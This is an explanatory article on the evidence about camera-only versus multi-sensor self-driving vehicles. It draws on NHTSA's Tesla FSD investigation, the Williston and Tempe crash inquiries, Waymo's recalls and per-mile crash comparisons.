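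The cart also had trouble with conflicting evidence. A stationary object at a safe distance sometimes appeared too close for a moment, and a single braking command then brought the cart to a complete stop. The researchers proposed waiting for several consecutive commands before braking, which would reduce false alarms but delay braking. A taxi that receives 20 commands a second and waits for five in a row brakes 0.2 seconds later and travels another 3.3 metres at 60 kilometres an hour. The required detection distance rises from 32 to about 35 metres, so the manufacturer has to repeat the detection tests at the new distance.

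The safety case for a three-sensor taxi with a single fused network doesn't need the independence claim, but it must show that the network makes at most one late detection in 100,000 encounters. It must still show that the sensors are aligned and that the network works safely when one of them fails. If a separate vote can override the network, as in BMW's traffic-jam system, the safety case can rely on the vote instead.

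If a software update retrains only the camera network in the voting taxi, the tests of the lidar and radar channels remain valid, as does the evidence on how often those two fail together. The manufacturer still has to repeat the camera tests and measure again how often the camera fails together with each of the others. Retraining a fused network puts all the detection evidence in doubt, because it can change how the network uses every sensor.

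## What do crashes and fleet records show about camera-only and multi-sensor vehicles?

A safety case predicts how often a vehicle will fail, and crashes on public roads can show that the prediction was too low. The most detailed official record about a camera-only system comes from NHTSA's investigation of Full Self-Driving (FSD), which Tesla sells to private owners. FSD steers, accelerates and brakes, but a driver must supervise it.

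### Tesla's cameras in glare and dust

NHTSA opened the investigation on 17 October 2024, after four reported crashes in poor visibility. On 18 March 2026, the agency upgraded it to an engineering analysis, the last stage before it closes a case or seeks a recall, according to Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026). By then the agency had identified nine crashes, which killed one person and injured another. The investigation now covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles.

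When Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021, it added a condition monitor, of the kind described earlier, to recognise when the cameras cannot see well and warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the summary that closed the first stage of its investigation, finds that in the crashes it reviewed, the monitor did not recognise common conditions such as glare and airborne dust, or warned the driver only immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers also revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each of these FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

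If a car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour warns its driver one second before impact, it has 28 metres left in which to stop. The car in the earlier examples needs 78 metres, even if the driver reacts in half a second, which is faster than most drivers manage when they are not expecting to brake. The supervising driver of a camera-only car is also a poor backup when low sun or a cloud of dust impairs the cameras, because the same conditions impair human eyes.

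Tesla reported a fatal crash from the previous November to NHTSA on 27 June 2024, and started work on an update to the monitor the next day. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed. This doesn't show how many dangerous episodes the new monitor catches, because the nine cases are all crashes and leave out every drive in which a warning came in time. Even if they were a random sample, three out of nine would be compatible with a true share between 7 and 70 percent. "Affected" may also mean only that the driver would have been warned earlier. NHTSA opened the second stage with concerns about the monitor "both as originally deployed and later updated", and is examining six more recent incidents.

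Radar would plausibly have helped in some of the nine crashes, but nobody outside Tesla can say in how many. Radar works in glare and dust, and even older automotive radars follow a moving vehicle ahead well. They are much worse at detecting a stopped vehicle or a pedestrian. NHTSA's summaries do not show whether the vehicles that the system lost track of were moving, and the agency has published no reconstruction with radar data.

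### What NHTSA asked Tesla

On 2 July 2026 the agency sent Tesla 24 requests. Several of them, in NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), would supply numbers that earlier calculations had to assume:

- the greatest distance at which the sensors detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare
- the time between the first appearance of an obscured view, the monitor's recognition of it, the alert and the handover to the driver
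- the monitor's correct and false alarms, and its correct and false all-clears, before and after the update
- changes that Tesla made to reduce unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and whether they led to more misses
- the miles driven each month with FSD, with Tesla's simpler assistance functions and by hand

The letter also asks why Tesla changed an alert in 2024. The warning "FSD Degraded" went from red to yellow and lost its chime.

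The request that attracted the most attention concerns "Radar Saves Us", an internal document Tesla had submitted during the first stage. NHTSA considers it relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system, and has asked for the communications, test records and technical reports behind it. Electrek, which is openly critical of Tesla, infers that the document almost certainly contains an analysis in which radar detects what cameras miss. That is a reasonable guess, but the title is weak evidence for it, because the document could describe a handful of cases or a proposal that later tests did not support.

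Tesla had to answer by 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline for eight of the answers, including the one about the radar document, to 23 September. News reports up to early December 2026 mention neither a recall nor the end of the investigation.

Tesla's reply is not publicly known, and much of it may remain confidential. According to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025), Tesla asked for confidential treatment of an entire earlier response, so there is no public version. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025), Tesla sought the same protection for marked material on 22 reported incidents.

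The nine crashes cannot be used to calculate a crash rate. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labels had prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting. The investigation also provides little evidence about driving at night or in ordinary rain. NHTSA defines reduced visibility to include only conditions that the vehicle cannot clear, and notes in its letter that headlights and wipers may deal with darkness and rain.

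Other investigations of Tesla are even less relevant to the choice of sensors. Electrek (2026) reports that NHTSA opened one in October 2025 over 58 incidents, including some in which cars ran red lights or crossed into opposing lanes. Adding radar or lidar would not have helped a car that misread a traffic light. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) concerns how Tesla certified a car without manual controls, not the car's sensors.

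Individual crashes can be just as hard to interpret. On 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove through a motorway closure in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) reports that the driver said he had been asleep with FSD on. Investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active or that the cameras had trouble with the flares and flashing lights at the scene.

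### Crashes with radar or lidar on board

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S running Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, hit the side of a trailer crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. The car had a forward camera and a radar. It was travelling at 74 miles (119 kilometres) an hour, and neither the car nor the driver braked.

The car had enough time to stop. NHTSA's inquiry, closed in January 2017, concluded that the trailer should have been visible to the driver for at least seven seconds before the crash. In that time the car travelled about 230 metres, more than twice the 108 metres that the stopping formula gives for its speed.

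NHTSA traced the failure to what the sensors' software was designed to detect. The camera software had learned to recognise vehicles mainly from images of their rear ends, and the radar software was designed for vehicles travelling in the same direction, so neither was suited to detecting the side of a trailer. Musk also said at the time that the radar software ignored objects that looked like overhead signs, to avoid false braking. Cameras and radar work on different physical principles, but both failed here because engineers had designed them to prevent rear-end collisions.

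The rule for combining the sensors mattered too. In *Upgrading Autopilot* (2016), published four months after the crash, Tesla said that radar had been a supplement to the camera and could now act as a primary sensor, without the camera confirming its detections. This moved the system from something like requiring both sensors to agree towards accepting a detection from either one. The change was expected to increase false alarms, which Tesla hoped to limit by having its fleet record the positions of harmless signs and bridges. It did not solve the problem. In March 2019 a Tesla Model 3 with cameras and radar drove under a crossing trailer in Delray Beach, Florida, and its driver also died.

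An Uber test car equipped with lidar struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road at night. The car, a modified Volvo, also had eight radars and ten cameras. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates major transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the software's output in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

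| Seconds before impact | Reported as | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other object (lidar) | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 1.5 | Other object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

At about 70 kilometres an hour, a car travels roughly 110 metres in 5.6 seconds. This car needed about 41 metres to stop. Judged only on whether it detected an object, the perception system did very well, since it reported one at more than twice the stopping distance.

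The failure came afterwards. Each time the software changed the object's class, it discarded the object's earlier positions when predicting its path, so it never detected that she was steadily crossing the road. It also did not allow for pedestrians who cross away from a crossing. When it finally detected the danger, 1.2 seconds before impact, it delayed its response for another second, as Uber had programmed it to do because of false alarms. By then the car could no longer avoid her. The software was not designed to brake hard when braking could not prevent a collision, and the safety driver was looking at her phone.

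The Volvo had its own emergency braking system, but Uber switched it off while Uber's software was driving, partly because the additional radars Uber had installed used the same frequencies as Volvo's radar and the two might have interfered with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with its system on. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 miles an hour in the other three. An independent system with the authority to brake would probably have saved her.

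Uber replayed the recorded sensor data through revised software. It told the NTSB that the revised software classified the pedestrian correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact and started braking about half a second later. The sensor data were identical, so the difference came entirely from the software.

The crashes in Florida and Arizona show that having sensors that can physically register an obstacle is not enough to make a vehicle safe. They do not prove that extra sensors are useless, because investigators have far more reason to examine a crash than a drive on which radar detected a stopped car in fog and no crash followed.

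### Waymo's recalls

Waymo has the most driverless experience with vehicles that combine cameras, radar and lidar, and its recalls show what such vehicles can still hit. In the United States, a manufacturer files a recall even if the remedy is a software update it has already installed.

| Recall | Vehicles | What happened | Reported problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 444 | Two taxis hit the same pickup truck while another vehicle was towing it at an odd angle | Wrong prediction of the truck's movement |
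| June 2024 | 672 | A taxi hit a wooden utility pole in an alley | The software rated the damage from hitting the pole too low, and the map lacked a road edge |
| May 2025 | 1,212 | Taxis hit chains, gates and similar barriers; Waymo knew of 16 such collisions, none with injuries | Software that made such collisions more likely |

The recalls for the pickup truck and the pole concern how the software handled an object, as in the Uber crash. It is not clear that more sensors would have helped.

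The chains and gates may be different, because lidar, radar and cameras can all give weak evidence of the same thin obstacle. If neighbouring lidar beams are 0.2 degrees apart, they are about 10 centimetres apart at 30 metres, so a chain one centimetre thick can hang between them. Older radar has too little angular resolution to outline the chain, and in a camera image it may cover only a pixel or two. The recall does not establish that weak sensor evidence was the cause, because a car can also detect a gate and wrongly treat the gap beside it as a way through.

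Recalls list failures but not how many similar obstacles the cars avoided, so they don't show whether a camera-only fleet of the same size would have hit fewer chains or many more.

### Crashes per mile

Comparing fleets requires dividing each fleet's crashes by the distance it drove. Under a 2021 standing order, NHTSA requires companies to report crashes that involve automated driving or driver assistance. The reports do not include fleet mileage, so researchers have to get it from the companies or estimate it.

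Waymo's published data cover 96 million driverless miles up to June 2025 and show about 0.8 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, against about 4.0 for human drivers in the same cities. In February 2026, Waymo reported 127 million driverless miles up to September 2025, with 90 percent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had.

In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (2025), Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo compared the company's taxis with human drivers, adjusting the human crash rates for where in each city the taxis drive. The taxis had 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85 percent fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries. The serious-injury figure is uncertain because it is based on few crashes. These are the company's own figures, but the method has passed peer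 review.

Tesla's robotaxi record is much more limited. Electrek counted at least 14 incidents in the Austin fleet from June 2025 to early 2026. Tesla had the crash descriptions redacted, so outsiders cannot tell whether a taxi drove into something or another driver hit it from behind. In a separate report in February 2026, Electrek estimated from Tesla's quarterly figures that the fleet had driven about 800,000 miles.

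| | Waymo | Tesla robotaxis |
|---|---|---|
| Period | To June 2025 | June 2025 to January 2026 |
| Distance | 96 million miles | About 800,000 miles (estimate) |
| Events | Crashes with a reported injury | All crashes in the federal reports |
| Rate per million miles | 0.8 | 17.5 |
| Human comparison | 4.0 injury crashes, same cities | 4.4 minor collisions, average US driver, by Tesla's count |
| Person in the car to intervene | No | Yes, on nearly all trips |

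Tesla's figure of 17.5 includes scrapes at walking speed, while Waymo's figure of 0.8 counts only crashes with an injury. Dividing one by the other therefore does not show that Tesla's taxis are 22 times as dangerous. The comparison with human drivers is also doubtful, because people do not report many of their minor collisions.

With only fourteen crashes, the long-run average could plausibly be anywhere from one crash per 34,000 miles to one per 105,000. Even the best rate in that range is much worse than the one crash per 229,000 miles that Tesla gives for human drivers, so the early record is a bad sign. It is also out of date. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) puts the fleet at about 1,000 vehicles in October 2026. If each drove 100 miles a day, they would cover 800,000 miles in eight days.

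### Why the rates do not isolate the sensors

The difference between the two fleets' crash rates would combine the effect of the sensors with the effects of everything else that differs between the companies, even if we had perfect crash counts and exact mileage for both fleets.

A difference in the types of road the fleets drive on can alone reverse which fleet has the lower overall crash rate. In the following invented example, the multi-sensor fleet's crash rate is 20 percent lower than the camera-only fleet's on each type of road.

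| | Camera-only fleet | Multi-sensor fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per million miles, quiet suburbs | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Crashes per million miles, dense city | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| Share of miles in the dense city | 10% | 90% |
| **Crashes per million miles, overall** | **1.4** | **3.7** |

The safer fleet has 2.6 times the overall crash rate because it does most of its driving where crashes are common. Weather can distort the comparison in the same way. A company that withdraws its cars from fog will have a better record in its remaining miles than one that keeps driving in fog.

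Supervision distorts the comparison in the other direction. If a safety monitor in the passenger seat prevents nine collisions in ten, the fleet's recorded rate is a tenth of what it would be without the monitor. In private cars using FSD, the driver does the monitoring. NHTSA counts a crash in the visibility investigation if FSD was on at any time in the 15 seconds before it, so a driver's late attempt to take over does not remove the crash from the count.

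Waymo also relies on detailed maps that show where to expect kerbs and traffic lights, and it has worked on its driving software since 2009, when it was a Google project. If it removed its lidars and its crash rate doubled, the rate would still be well below the human rate in Waymo's own figures. A reader who compared only the fleets' totals might then conclude that a camera-based taxi was safe because it had no lidar.

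Crash reporting also differs, because the federal order requires reports of minor crashes involving driverless fleets but mainly serious ones involving driver assistance. A company whose cars automatically send back detailed data will also learn of more of its crashes.

The fleet records therefore show only that Waymo's vehicles, which use cameras, radar, lidar and detailed maps, can drive in several American cities with far fewer injuries than human drivers cause. No operator of a camera-only fleet has published comparable evidence, and it remains unknown how much of Waymo's result depends on lidar or radar.

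### Replaying drives without one sensor

A direct experiment would keep the roads and the traffic the same and change only the sensors. A company that records data from all its sensors could do this in five steps:

1. It selects encounters from the recordings without using the output of any of the detectors under test, so that obstacles which all of them missed are included.
2. It trains one perception system on all the sensors and another on the cameras alone, with equal effort. Simply blanking the lidar is unfair, as BEVFusion's drop to zero without lidar showed.
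3. It sets the thresholds so that both systems cause the same number of unnecessary braking manoeuvres.
4. It counts how often each system reports an obstacle too late to stop, separately for glare, fog, darkness and clear weather.
5. It repeats the late cases in a simulator in which the car can slow down or steer.

Comparing the two systems on the same encounters takes much less data than proving that either is safe. Suppose that in 100,000 encounters the camera-only system is late ten times and the full system twice, and that both are late in one of those encounters. Only the encounters in which exactly one system is late help compare them. The camera-only system is late in nine of these and the full system in one. If the extra sensors made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2 percent of the time.

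Waymo probably has enough recordings. At an average of 15 miles an hour, its 127 million miles represent about 8.5 million hours of driving. If a vehicle encounters a pedestrian once every ten hours, as in the sample safety case, that driving includes about 850,000 encounters.

No company appears to have published such a comparison. The closest results come from the research datasets discussed earlier. In the study by Kumar and colleagues, for instance, lidar alone did far better than cameras alone. But that result is for academic networks drawing boxes around objects in single frames, using data from an older test car with six cameras. It does not show how a camera network trained on data from millions of cars would compare.

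Tesla's removal of radar was a natural experiment, since cars built shortly before and after the change had similar owners and drove on similar roads. The public evidence from it is mixed. In February 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation after 354 complaints about sudden unnecessary braking in Tesla's 2021 and 2022 models. Many of these cars had no radar, but complaints are a poor measure of how often cars brake unnecessarily, and press coverage may have prompted more complaints. In the same year, a camera-only Model Y earned 98 percent of the points for safety assistance from Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme. Those tests include automatic braking for cars and pedestrians, but not driving into low sun or a dust storm.

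Tesla may already have the missing comparison between camera-only and multi-sensor systems. In its July letter, NHTSA asks Tesla for any validation it did in poor visibility, before or after it switched to cameras alone, and for comparisons between configurations. If Tesla ran both systems on the same drives, the results would be more informative than any of the crash totals above.

### The practical case for cameras alone

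In private messages that Electrek published, Musk wrote that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision", and justified leaving radar out by saying that no such radar existed at the time. Electrek replies that imaging radar is now widely available. The stronger arguments for a camera-only car are about cost, data and engineering.

A sensor that costs 1,000 dollars would add 3.2 billion dollars to the cost of a fleet of 3.2 million cars. But lidar has become much cheaper. The Chinese manufacturer Hesai announced in 2024 that its main model would cost less than 200 dollars the following year, which would bring the total below 640 million dollars. The price matters less for a taxi, since a 10,000-dollar set of sensors adds only 4 cents a mile if the taxi drives 250,000 miles.

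Whether 200 dollars is too much for a sensor depends on how much harm it prevents. About 1.2 people die per 100 million miles driven in the United States, which is 0.0018 deaths per car over 150,000 miles. American regulators value preventing one death at roughly 13 million dollars, so preventing all of these deaths would be worth about 23,000 dollars per car. A sensor that prevented only 1 percent of them would be worth about 230 dollars per car, before counting injuries. The cost argument against lidar was therefore good when lidars cost thousands of dollars, but it is now much weaker unless the extra sensor prevents almost nothing.

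Low cost also improves safety by putting the system into more cars. A cheap system that prevents 30 percent of crashes in ten million cars would prevent five times as many as an expensive one that prevents 60 percent in one million similar cars. This is a good argument for cheap emergency braking. It is weaker for driverless taxis, because the operator has to show that each vehicle is safe enough without a driver, regardless of fleet size.

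A large fleet also records more rare events. Three million cars that each drive 10,000 miles a year would meet a one-in-a-million-miles situation 30,000 times a year, while three thousand taxis at 50,000 miles each would meet it 150 times. The extra examples are a great advantage for training a camera network, but they help less in finding what the cameras miss, because nothing else in the car measures the scene. Tesla apparently sees some value in checking cameras against lidar, since the lidar maker Luminar named Tesla as its largest lidar customer in early 2024. The advantage in rare events comes from the number of cars, not the absence of radar, so a fleet of the same size with a cheap radar in each car would collect the same images, plus a second measurement of many of the objects in them.

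The engineering argument for camera-only cars is that they don't need to synchronise different kinds of sensor or keep a lidar aligned with the cameras, so they avoid the matching errors that can cancel the benefit of checking one sensor against another. A small team that cannot control these errors may well build a safer car with one type of sensor. That car then needs a reliable way to detect when its cameras cannot see, a function NHTSA is now investigating in Tesla's cars.
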